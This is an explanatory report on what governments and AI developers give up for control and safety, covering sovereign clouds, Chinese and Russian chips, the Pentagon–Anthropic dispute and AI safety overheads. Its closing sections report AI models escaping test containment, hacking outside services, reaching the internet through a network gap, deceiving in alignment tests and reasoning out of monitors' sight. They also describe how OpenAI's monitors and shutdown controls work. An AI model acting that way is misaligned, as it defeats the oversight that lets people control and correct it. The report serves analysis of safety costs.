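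The clearest evidence of willingness comes from buyers whom the civil rules do not bind. Americans who build their own aircraft may fit uncertified instruments, and many do, even though they will be aboard if something fails. Some of those instruments are very good, so the choice is as much a judgement about the value of the paperwork as about safety. Civil regulators generally have no authority over military aircraft either, but Hilderman reports that most military avionics projects now have to follow DO-178C. Defence ministries imposed that requirement on their own suppliers and pay for it in the price of the aircraft. They also lose the crew and the aircraft if the software fails, and no rival can take their business while they wait for a slower, more expensive program.

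## Paying more for technology under national control

Defence ministries pay for certified software because they would lose an aircraft and its crew in a crash. Many governments also pay to buy or build sovereign technology so that foreigners can't read their data or cut off their computers. The evidence for this comes from prices, purchasing rules and market shares. Price lists show the size of a penalty, but not how many buyers accepted it. Purchasing rules show what a government will impose on its own offices and companies. Market shares show what buyers chose, but some buyers may have chosen a domestic product because it was cheaper.

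### Three reasons to buy at home

Some buyers want to keep their data away from foreign courts. The consultancy BCG explains that the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities demand data from any American cloud company, even if the data is stored in Europe or Asia. They can therefore still demand data that has been moved to a server in Paris if an American company runs the server.

Others want to keep working if a foreign government cuts off their supplier. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on a prosecutor at the International Criminal Court, and a global cloud provider helped disable the prosecutor's email account, according to the consultancy Bain. The provider later said it would not intervene in similar cases, but by October the court had announced it would replace its office software with openDesk, an open-source alternative.

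Governments also want to support domestic industry. Rene Buest, an analyst at the research company Gartner (2026), described the goal of spending on sovereign clouds as keeping "wealth generation within their own borders". A government that pays extra for this reason is buying jobs and tax revenue, and might do so even if no foreign court or sanction threatened it. Only the extra money spent on protection from foreign courts and supply cut-offs is a payment for control. Buyers seldom reveal how much of a premium they would assign to each aim. The aims also overlap, because a country with no technology companies of its own would struggle to survive a cut-off.

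The aims can require different purchases.

| What a European buyer uses | Out of reach of American courts? | Keeps working after an American cut-off? | Money stays in Europe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American cloud with servers in Europe | no | no | a little |
| European company running American cloud software | probably, if no American firm can reach the data | for a while, without updates | partly |
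| European company running open-source software | probably | yes, until imported hardware wears out | mostly |

French policy separates two kinds of control. An official from Dinum, the state's digital directorate, told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that the directorate seeks immunity from foreign law and the ability to replace any component of its systems. For sensitive data, it relies on SecNumCloud, a French security certificate that a cloud company can obtain only if non-European laws cannot give anyone access to the data.

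### What sovereign clouds cost

BCG published these premiums over ordinary cloud services in 2025.

| Service | Premium | Main buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Google's sovereign cloud | 10–20% | governments and regulated firms outside the US |
| Oracle EU Sovereign Cloud | 15–30% | European governments and regulated firms |
| AWS GovCloud (Amazon) | 20–30% | US agencies and their contractors |
| Microsoft Azure Government | 15–25% | US agencies and their contractors |

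These are list prices. BCG says cloud companies offer early customers large discounts and free credits, so the premium they actually pay can be well below the one list prices suggest. BCG advises companies on cloud purchases, so it has an interest in the subject, but no obvious reason to exaggerate the premium.

The American government services are only loosely comparable with the other two. An American agency does not need to hide its data from American courts, so it is paying for screened staff, separate equipment and compliance with federal rules. Customers reach GovCloud over the internet, so it is not air-gapped, although BCG describes it that way. Amazon runs other clouds for classified work.

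Few organizations pay the premium on everything, so their overall penalty may be much smaller than the premium on their most sensitive work. BCG describes a mixed arrangement in which organizations keep regulated data on a sovereign cloud and do testing and less sensitive analysis on an ordinary one. If a company spends $10 million a year on cloud services and moves a fifth of its work to a service that costs 25% more, its bill rises by $500,000, or 5%.

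Gartner forecast that the world would spend $80 billion on sovereign cloud infrastructure in 2026.

| Region | 2025 | 2026 forecast | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | $37.5 billion | $47.4 billion | 26% |
| North America | $12.7 billion | $16.4 billion | 29% |
| Europe | $6.9 billion | $12.6 billion | 83% |
| Everywhere else | $2.2 billion | $4.1 billion | 83% |
| World | $59.3 billion | $80.4 billion | 36% |

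Most of this money would have gone to cloud services anyway, so the total is a poor measure of the penalty. If all the spending outside China carried a premium of 15–30%, the premium would total $4 billion to $8 billion. Gartner also expected 80% of sovereign cloud spending to come from new systems, or from old ones that had not yet moved to any cloud. Choosing a local supplier for a new system is much easier than leaving a foreign supplier that already runs an old one.

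European clouds can also be cheaper than American ones. *Cheaper, Actually* (2026), a blog post that argues for buying European, compares the monthly price of a small rented server. Amazon charges about $30, the French companies OVHcloud and Scaleway charge €10–15, and the German company Hetzner charges €3.79. Amazon also charges about $90 per terabyte to send data out of its cloud after a small free allowance. Hetzner has a much larger free allowance and charges €1 per terabyte after that.

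The post concedes that the American companies offer more features. European versions of "serverless" computing, in which a customer pays only when a piece of code runs, are less mature and seldom cheaper for small users. The author considers the missing features unimportant to most public bodies and smaller firms. Buyers seem to disagree, or to find switching too difficult. A study discussed in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 36* (2026), the record of a parliamentary hearing, estimated that European companies make 83% of their cloud and software purchases from American suppliers. If the European services really are several times cheaper, those companies are turning down a large saving. For them, the penalty for using a European cloud must lie mostly in lost features and the work of moving, which are not included in list prices.

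Strict certification may raise the price again. OVHcloud's *SNC Cloud Platform* (2026) lists a SecNumCloud server with two processor cores and eight gigabytes of memory at €66.67 a month. Two of the small servers in the blog post's comparison would provide the same memory for €20–30. The certified server may also be faster, so this comparison is too rough to show how much certification adds to the price. Scaleway promises to charge no premium for its own SecNumCloud servers when they become available, but customers will need one of its paid support plans.

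Airbus decided in 2026 to transfer 70 of its most critical applications from Amazon to Scaleway, as Stanciuc reported in *Airbus moves critical apps off AWS to a French cloud* (2026). Airbus competes with Boeing for almost every large sale, but it also has unusually valuable secrets and would bear the loss itself if an American rival or government learned them. It chose to move its most critical applications rather than everything, in line with BCG's mixed arrangement. Without the two suppliers' prices, outsiders cannot tell whether Airbus accepted a penalty.

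### France's health data leaves Microsoft

The French Health Data Hub gives researchers access to medical records covering tens of millions of people. In 2019 the government put the hub on Microsoft's Azure cloud without a competitive tender, according to the Reuters journalist Marchandon. The choice was controversial from the start because the data could fall under American law. *Are We Ready?* (Guardans, 2026) reports that the government promised in 2020 to leave Microsoft but did not, that a law of May 2024 then required sovereign hosting, and that by early 2026 the decree needed to apply the law was more than a year late.

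The decree finally came on April 14, 2026, according to LSTI's *SecNumCloud, one of Europe's most demanding security standards*. On April 23 the hub announced that it had chosen Scaleway. The hub's director, Hela Ghariani, described the penalty under oath six days later, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 33* (2026).

Eight cloud companies had made offers, but none met all of the hub's more than 350 technical requirements. Ghariani thought that the hub and Scaleway could work around the missing functions without unreasonable delay or loss of security. Scaleway's offer was among the cheapest, and she expected its running costs to be similar to Microsoft's, though the two sides had not yet discussed discounts for reserving capacity. The main extra expense would be running both platforms for 12 to 18 months, because more than 250 research projects were still using the old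 one.

Ghariani also told the inquiry that the migration itself carried no extra cost, because the hub's own developers would do most of it. But the work took time they would otherwise have spent improving the service for researchers.

Staying with Microsoft had a penalty too. France's data protection authority had refused to let the hub hold a permanent copy of the main national health insurance database while the copy would be subject to American law, so staff had to send code to the insurer, which ran it and extracted the data. Once the hub has a copy on Scaleway, expected between late 2026 and early 2027, it can prepare the data itself and hopes to serve researchers much faster. The penalty came from a French legal decision rather than a fault in Microsoft's technology, but it meant that the sovereign cloud might serve researchers better overall.

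The timing suggests that the government would accept only a limited penalty for national control, and it may have waited until that penalty was small. For six years, successive governments said they wanted to move the data but left it where it was. They acted once French cloud companies offered most of what the hub needed. Between 2023 and 2026, Ghariani saw these companies add better control of users' access, encryption keys and the software that runs applications across many servers.

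Other parts of the French state have been slower. Testimony to the Assemblée nationale criticized the ministries of justice and culture and the social ministries for using clouds that did not follow official policy. Operators of vital services also relied heavily on non-European clouds. Hospitals' research databases had received €75 million in public money. In November 2026 the national audit court regretted that the rules for these databases did not always require the highest level of sovereignty, as Boero reported in *75 millions d'euros pour les données de santé des hôpitaux* (2026).

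Ghariani recalled that French concerns about foreign law also found little support when EU countries negotiated common rules for health data in 2021 and 2022. The final rules require countries to keep the data in Europe but do not require protection from foreign courts, so an American company with a data centre in Frankfurt can comply. Most EU governments evidently accepted a cheap and visible requirement, but not stricter protection that might have restricted their choice of supplier.

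### China replaces American computers and software

China's government has pushed much harder for domestic technology, in a campaign called Xinchuang, loosely "IT innovation". Its leaders became more determined after Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that American agencies had hacked Chinese phone networks and universities, as Lin reported in *China Intensifies Push to ‘Delete America’ From Its Technology* (2024). American sanctions on the Chinese electronics company Huawei later made them fear being cut off from American technology. Lim (2024), in *Beijing reportedly doesn’t want Intel, AMD or Microsoft on its government computers*, cites a report that this fear led officials to speed up their plans in 2021.

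On December 26, 2023, the Chinese government issued purchasing guidelines that limited its departments to "safe and reliable" processors, and the state testing agency published a list of approved ones, all from Chinese companies. Departments also had to phase out Microsoft Windows in favour of Chinese operating systems. A foreign chipmaker that wanted approval would have to hand over its complete design documents and code. Intel and AMD, the American companies that make most processors for personal computers, were unlikely to agree.

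Some of the approved processors still depend on foreign technology. Processors from Huawei and the state-backed company Phytium use a basic design from Arm, a British company, and the Chinese operating systems are mostly versions of Linux. A foreign court cannot easily use Arm's design or Linux to obtain Chinese data. If China were cut off from this technology, existing machines would keep working, but Chinese companies might be unable to develop new designs.

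Lin reported that in September 2022 the agency supervising state-owned companies issued a separate order, Document 79, which required companies in finance, energy and other sectors to replace foreign software by 2027 and report their progress every quarter. The order was so sensitive that senior officials and executives could read it but not copy it.

The published text of Document 79 does not include the 2027 deadline. CSET's *Notice on the Initiative to Launch Value Creation Benchmarking Against World-Class Enterprises*, a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, urges state firms to become more efficient and innovative but does not mention foreign software. The text also refers to the Communist Party's 20th congress, which took place in October 2022, so it cannot date from September. Either Lin's sources had the date wrong or two documents share the number. The evidence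 for the deadline therefore consists of accounts from people who had seen or heard of the order, and state bodies' purchases.

Chinese buyers changed what they bought. In 2018 the customs office in Ningbo asked for servers from brands such as Dell with Intel processors, but five years later it asked for Chinese servers with Huawei processors. Hewlett Packard Enterprise earned an estimated 14.1% of its revenue in China in 2018 and 4% in 2023. Dell's share of the Chinese market for personal computers fell by almost half in five years, to 8%.

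Market shares don't measure how much of this switching was reluctant. The Chinese software company Yonyou was already the largest supplier of business management software by 2021, a year before Document 79, with 40% of the market. The e-commerce company Alibaba replaced its Oracle databases with its own in 2016. Many private companies probably chose Chinese products because they were cheaper or worked better with WeChat, the messaging app that Chinese businesses use in place of email.

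The penalty was clearest in operating systems. A local official told Lin that in 2016, opening and closing one spreadsheet took an entire day on KylinOS, a Chinese system developed by a company with military links. By 2024 he compared it with Windows 7, released in 2009. This is one official's impression, but it suggests that the approved system was still about 15 years behind, and that the penalty had fallen considerably since 2016.

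Part of that improvement came from the policy itself. Software companies need users to find their mistakes, and China's state sector, which spent about $6.6 trillion in 2022, supplied those users. Its early users accepted bad software partly so that later users would have something better. This makes it especially hard to separate what the state sector gave up for control from what it gave up to support industry.

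State-owned companies were less willing than the Chinese government to switch to domestic technology. Some delayed replacing the foreign products that their core business relied on, because they doubted that the Chinese ones would be stable or fast enough. Replacing a bank's payments database could stop payments, a far more serious problem than the irritation a new word processor might cause. The bank's managers would be blamed for such a failure, while the state would get most of the benefit of surviving American sanctions.

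### Nvidia's chips and Huawei's

AI developers need large numbers of specialized chips, and the American company Nvidia makes the most popular ones. Since 2022 the United States has restricted which of these chips Chinese companies can buy. China's government has discouraged its companies from buying some of the chips that the United States still allows. When a Chinese developer uses a slower chip, either government's policy may be the reason.

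| Date | What happened | Type |
|---|---|---|
| From October 2022 | The US bans exports of Nvidia's best chips to China | imposed shortage |
| Summer 2025 | Chinese regulators press companies not to buy Nvidia's H20, a model slowed down to comply with US rules | refusal |
| November 2025 | China reportedly bars foreign AI chips from new data centres that receive state money | refusal |
| Reported November 5, 2026 | China withholds approval for about 600,000 of Nvidia's faster H200 chips | refusal |
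| November 16, 2026 | The US restricts Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad | imposed shortage |
| November 17, 2026 | Nvidia announces that it will stop selling the H200 in China | imposed shortage |

China's voluntary performance penalty was only the gap between the best chips it could still buy and the ones it used. The manufacturers' specifications give a first estimate of this gap. Calculation speed matters most for training a model, while memory speed often matters more for running it.

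| Chip | Trillion calculations per second (16-bit) | Memory speed (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 4.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 780 | 3.2 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B200 (banned for China) | about 2,250 | 8.0 |

China gave up little performance by refusing the H20, because Huawei's 910C was five times as fast at calculation and only 20% slower at moving data. It gave up more by refusing the H200, since a Chinese company that used a 910C instead lost about a fifth of the calculation speed and a third of the memory speed. The 910C performs about 1,470 trillion fewer calculations per second than the B200. The American ban on the B200 accounts for 86% of that gap (the difference between the B200 and the H200), and China's refusal of the H200 accounts for the other 14%.

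Huawei's chips perform worse in practice than their specifications suggest. Researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reportedly found that the 910C ran models at about 60% of the speed of the H100, an older Nvidia chip that calculates as fast as the H200. Huawei can make up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Analysts at SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that its system of 384 chips outperformed Nvidia's best system, which had 72, but used about 2.3 times as much electricity per calculation. Under a roadmap Huawei published in September 2025, its 2026 chips would perform about half as many 8-bit calculations per second as the H200, which went on sale in 2024, and it would not catch up with that chip until late 2027.

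Software adds another penalty. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. Training kept failing, even after Huawei sent a team of engineers to help. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training, kept Huawei's chips for running the model, and missed its planned May release. If the report was right, the attempt delayed DeepSeek by several months in a very competitive market. DeepSeek had made the attempt at the government's request, and it gave up training on Huawei's chips once it saw how large the penalty was.

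Other Chinese developers also preferred Nvidia when they had a choice. Nvidia still held 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to an analyst quoted in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). Developers also rented Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, which supplied about 30% of their computing power by late 2026. Renting abroad did not protect them from an American cut-off, so these companies valued that protection much less than better chips.

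The government's refusal of the 600,000 H200s is the best evidence that it would accept a large penalty. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that Chinese firms could rent computing power abroad equivalent to one million H100s by the end of 2026. If that was 30% of their total, the total was about 3.3 million, and the blocked shipment would have added about 18%. The two estimates come from different organizations, so the result is approximate.

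This penalty is larger than the difference in specifications, because Huawei could not supply 600,000 replacement chips. SMIC, the main Chinese chip manufacturer, was already using 98% of its capacity, and customers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips. A developer that could not get an H200 might therefore get no chip at all. The refusal may also have been temporary, or a way of bargaining with Washington, in which case the government accepted a delay rather than a permanent loss.

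The refusal also supported Chinese chipmakers, which would have sold fewer chips later if developers had stocked up on Nvidia's. The Chinese government could defend this as preparation for a cut-off, and its case soon grew stronger. The H200 sales had depended on an arrangement between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump, under which the chips passed through the United States so that the US government could collect a 25% tariff. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the company ended the sales within days of Huang's resignation. Huang returned as chief executive on November 23, but Kok and colleagues found that few people in China expected the sales to resume.

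The new American rule on data centres abroad threatens a larger loss than China's refusal did. The Institute for Progress had expected the computing power that Chinese companies rented abroad to almost triple during 2027. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said having less of it would probably delay the company's next AI models and the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). Alibaba warned it might scale back its plans for new data centres. Smaller developers such as Moonshot AI were in a weaker position because they would have to rent computing power from larger rivals.

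The United States imposed all of this, so it isn't evidence of what Chinese companies would give up for control. Even the state-run Global Times relayed a forecast that restricted access to chips and to American models' outputs could widen the gap between the two countries' best AI models through 2027 (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). After mid-November 2026, Chinese developers can no longer legally buy Nvidia chips, so their use of Huawei's is almost no evidence of what they prefer.

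### Russian processors that customers turned down

Domestic technology can be too far behind for buyers to accept, even when the government favours it. Russia's purchasing rules have long favoured Russian equipment, and the Moscow company MCST designs the Elbrus processors. In 2021 Sberbank, the country's largest bank, tested servers with the eight-core Elbrus-8C against ones with a 20-core Intel processor. Its engineers complained that the Russian servers had too little memory, slow memory, too few cores and a low clock speed, and concluded that they did not meet the bank's requirements.

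The Russian state owns just over half of Sberbank, so the bank had political reasons to approve the Russian Elbrus processor. Its refusal is strong evidence that the performance penalty was too large for its work. Sberbank processes payments for most of the country's adults and would have lost customers if its systems had slowed down. Elbrus found more buyers among military and government bodies, which had smaller workloads, more sensitive information and no competitors.

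Sberbank's decision looks worse in hindsight, because Western companies stopped selling processors to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. But Elbrus would not have protected the bank for long, because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactured the chips, stopped supplying them at about the same time. TSMC also stopped making processors for Baikal Electronics, the other main Russian designer. Russian factories could make only much older kinds of chip, and when Baikal tried to do just the final packaging in Russia, more than half of the chips in early batches were reportedly defective.

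Customers who had bought Elbrus servers had therefore accepted a large penalty for very little protection against a cut-off. They got a processor whose design no American company controlled, which may have mattered to an intelligence agency. Even after the cut-off they had feared, many Russian companies kept buying Intel and AMD processors through traders in other countries, at higher prices and without warranties. They preferred an unreliable supply of fast chips to Russian ones.

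### The Pentagon turns away from Anthropic

Governments can also have disputes over control with domestic suppliers. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Claude became part of several military systems. Early in 2026 the two sides negotiated over Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

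When the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. The designations went well beyond ending the contract by restricting defence contractors' use of Claude. In a further order, Hegseth barred those contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. President Trump also banned the company's products across the government.

The Pentagon's argument resembles a state's fear that a supplier will cut it off. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes a judge's summary of Hegseth's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. A commander might reasonably accept a slightly worse model if its supplier could not object to a mission halfway through. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, also told Vincent that relying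 on a single company's model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because that company might fall behind its rivals.

Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance violated fundamental rights. In its view, the limits on these uses protected soldiers and civilians from the model's mistakes, so the Pentagon was giving up that protection as well as a supplier.

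The Pentagon's performance penalty is hard to measure. It planned to remove Claude by the end of August 2026, but according to iNews24, a South Korean news site relaying a BBC report, the actual date was about two months later because so many systems contained Claude. Michael considered the change a success and said users found Grok much faster than either Claude or ChatGPT. If the replacements were as good as he claimed, the Pentagon gave up little beyond the work of switching. It could refuse Anthropic's terms because several American companies sold models of similar quality, whereas Sberbank had no comparable Russian alternative to Intel.

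The courts disagreed about whether the Pentagon was really seeking control. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, finding that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1 and rejected the retaliation claim.

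If Judge Lin was right, part of the performance penalty served to punish Anthropic rather than to increase the Pentagon's control. The Pentagon could have escaped Anthropic's limits by choosing another supplier. Forbidding contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic gave the Pentagon no more control over its own weapons, and much of the burden fell on the contractors.

Anthropic also accepted a penalty when it refused the Pentagon's terms, which put a contract worth up to $200 million at risk. It presumably valued the limits, and any benefit to its reputation, at more than it expected to lose. It later put the damage from the designation at billions of dollars in lost business. Few people would have predicted that the government would blacklist an American company over contract terms, so Anthropic did not accept this larger loss in advance.

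## What AI developers and their customers have given up so far

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon put a contract of known value at risk, but most of what AI developers give up for safety is harder to measure. A model may score lower on tests, need more computing power or reach customers late, and its developer may not publish figures on these losses. Much of the recent evidence comes from OpenAI, which changed how it trains models after some of them broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

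### Test scores before and after safety training

OpenAI released InstructGPT even though the model had not fully recovered the test performance it lost in training, and no accident or law prompted that choice. In 2023, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 compared the model's scores on a set of exams before and after similar training. The average rose slightly, from 73.7% to 74.0%, so there was no performance penalty on those exams. But before the training, the probability that GPT-4 assigned to an answer closely matched how often such answers were right. Afterwards the match was much worse, a loss the exams did not measure.

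*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) cites two 2025 studies of how safety training weakens a model's abilities. Huang and colleagues found that it damaged reasoning more than other skills. Mou and colleagues found a small but measurable loss even with a method that makes only limited changes to the model. These are research experiments, and a developer with more data and more attempts may be able to keep the loss smaller, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT.

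To measure how much performance a commercial model loses to safety training, researchers would need the same model without that training, which developers seldom release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company now applies its alignment methods across more stages of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries tasks and learns from its scores. This makes the comparison harder to define, because if a model learns skills and good behaviour together, there is no earlier version that has the skills but not the safety training.

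### When safety and ability conflict

Young offers a geometric account of when a tax arises. A language model represents what it is working on as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in that space and each ability to another. Alignment training moves the point by at most a distance B, because developers limit how far training can change the model. The safety gain S is how far the point moves in the safety direction, and the change in ability C is how far it moves in the ability's direction. If the angle between the two directions is α, the largest possible safety gain for a given change in ability is

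S = C × cos α + sin α × √(B² − C²)

The table applies this formula to five angles, with B set to 100.

| Angle between safety and the ability | Change in ability when safety rises by the full 100 | Largest safety gain with ability unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | +50 | 87 |
| 90° | 0 | 100 |
| 120° | −50 | 87 |
| 150° | −87 | 50 |
| 180° | −100 | 0 |

When the directions that improve safety and ability are 90° apart, a developer can improve safety without losing ability. At 120°, the largest possible safety gain lowers ability by 50 points, but a developer can get 87% of that gain without losing any ability. At 180°, any gain in safety reduces ability.

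Young defines the tax rate as the square of cos α, where α is the angle between the directions that represent safety and an ability. The rate is 25% at both 60° and 120°, so it measures how strongly the two are linked but not whether they help or hinder each other. Young says a rate of 100% means that any safety gain requires a loss of ability. By the formula, that is true only when the directions are opposite. The rate is also 100% when they are identical, in which case safety and the ability improve together.

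On this account, part of the overlap between safety and an ability may arise because a model has to fit many concepts into a limited number of dimensions. That part shrinks as models grow, unless the number of abilities grows just as fast. The rest comes from the subject itself. For example, refusing to help with biological weapons may always overlap with knowledge of biology. Researchers could tell the two apart by measuring the performance lost to safety on each task in models of different sizes and seeing where the loss stops shrinking.

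Several earlier findings fit this account, but Young does not offer them as evidence for it, since they would fit any theory in which the conflict can range from total to none. The account also assumes that models store safety and ability as straight-line directions. It is useful for now because it makes predictions that researchers can check, including how large the tax on a particular task will be, which it predicts before any safety training.

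### Safety classifiers became much cheaper

Developers also spend computing power on safety classifiers, which are programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to stop "universal jailbreaks", which are ways of phrasing requests that get a model to answer many forbidden questions, such as how to make chemical weapons.

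Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of attacks but refused many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing power. An updated version still used 23.7% more computing power and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. Anthropic estimated that the next generation needed only about 1% more computing power, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that it refused 0.05% of real traffic.

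Much of the saving came from reserving the full check for suspicious conversations. A very simple classifier screens every conversation using signals the model already produces internally, so it adds little computation, and only suspicious conversations go on to a larger classifier. If the first check adds 0.5% to the computation for every conversation, and 2% of conversations need a second check that adds 25%, the average increase is 1%. The paper also reports a 40-fold reduction in computation, but that is relative to a different classifier from the one that added 23.7%.

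No law or disaster forced Anthropic to adopt these classifiers. Its own safety policy required stronger protection for models that might help people make such weapons, and it first applied that standard to a product in May 2025. The 23.7% figure comes from tests of a research system, so it does not show that Anthropic would have accepted that much overhead for all its customers. The overhead and the refusals made the earlier system less practical to deploy. Similarly, Google adopted bounds checks for C++ widely once engineers had made their overhead low.

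### OpenAI's monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills behind controls meant to keep them off the internet. The models got around the controls and broke into part of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that they also hacked four other services.

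Until August, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. That month it began to require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also monitored all tool use by Astra, a stronger model then in development. Simple detectors check each piece of text a model produces and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. By November OpenAI was monitoring all use of its most advanced models in research and by its staff.

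OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers, a 20% performance tax in Leike's terms. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not say what share of its total computing it monitors. If it monitored a quarter, its total computing would rise by 5%.

A 20% overhead is twice what commercial software makers usually accept in products they ship. OpenAI could accept it partly because customers did not notice. A spokesperson said the cost related to internal research and the company would not pass it on. Software developers likewise put up with very slow testing tools that their customers never run. But AI companies compete on research speed, so this overhead could still help a rival. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in, though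 it admitted the incident had made them more urgent.

OpenAI has since extended monitoring to customers who use GPT-6 Astra with tools, and described the computing cost as significant. Customers bear some of the penalty too. CloudZero, which sells software for managing cloud spending, explains that the monitoring can stop a customer's automated task, and that OpenAI concedes it sometimes stops legitimate work. A false alarm at night could leave a job unfinished until someone arrives in the morning.

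OpenAI has also reportedly made a choice that saves computing power but makes monitoring harder. Fortune (2026) describes a report that Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it do some of its reasoning without writing it out in words. As a result, humans and monitoring software can no longer read all of the model's reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that can read a model's written reasoning catch more misbehaviour than monitors that see only its actions.

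In its own tests, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Many things changed between the two models, so the new technique may not be the reason. If it is, OpenAI was paying extra to monitor Astra while using a technique that made the monitoring less effective.

### Training without a live internet connection

*Managing frontier AI risk* reports that OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Each training job runs inside a sandbox that limits what the model can do. The sandbox runs on a simulated computer, which separates the job from the real one, in a cluster with no route to the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out of this setup so that staff can find weaknesses before they are exploited.

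This is network separation for AI models, and it probably has some of the drawbacks it had for Singapore's civil servants. A model learning to search the web, for example, would have to practise on stored pages. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure. Experts told Forlini that the computing power used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes staff time, rebuilt systems and delayed research.

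OpenAI does not isolate its models in every setting. Before a release, employees try the new model in their ordinary work, where it can use the internet, the company's messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk, and first tests how the model behaves and how well it can be monitored. A model without internet access or source code would be far less useful to OpenAI's engineers, so the company relies on the model's good behaviour, classifiers and monitoring instead. South Korea's financial regulator made a similar distinction when it exempted office software from network separation but kept the rule for sensitive data.

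### Two pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI's delays in 2026 had several causes, including its own safety rules, called the Preparedness Framework. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in the framework, and it slowed the model's development. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required it to do so.

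| When in 2026 | What OpenAI held back | What prompted it | Known length |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | research runs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | the Hugging Face break-in | varied, as each project had to meet new rules |
| August | reinforcement learning on new models meant for release | the break-in and Astra's hacking skills | two weeks |
| August | its largest planned reinforcement learning run | the same | still on hold on August 18 |
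| September 20 to October 1 | training and testing of its most capable models | a model in training reached the internet | 11 days |
| September 28 | release of GPT-6.1 Astra | poor results in alignment tests | a later version came out in November |

Forlini reports that the August pause was OpenAI's first for safety reasons. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that much of the work on Astra and hacking was still suspended when the company announced the pause. The delay to Astra itself seems to have lasted weeks. On September 1, twenty-five days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the critical rating and set out the safeguards for release.

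The September pause began with a much smaller incident. A model answering a research question in an environment that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses, and used it to question an outside chatbot. The monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI's procedure, announced in August, required staff to stop suspicious work if they could not show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The company had therefore taken on the burden of its new safeguards before getting their full benefit.

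OpenAI afterwards added two independent barriers and a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also abandoned the model involved and planned a new training run with better alignment. The discarded run is a development tax, possibly an expensive one, but neither the run's size nor its cost is public.

OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behaviour. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) said the release had been planned for October and relayed findings of more deception.

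GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026). OpenAI could keep selling its existing models until then, so it lost roughly a month or two of the extra business GPT-6.1 would have brought in, which is probably much less than a month's total revenue.

The two pauses together lasted 25 days, or about 7% of a year. If monitoring covered all of OpenAI's computing, a 20% overhead would mean the same computers did only 83% as much work, equivalent to losing 61 days a year. The real loss should be smaller, because OpenAI does not monitor all its computing and its research depends on more than computing power. Unlike a pause, though, the overhead lasts as long as the monitoring does.

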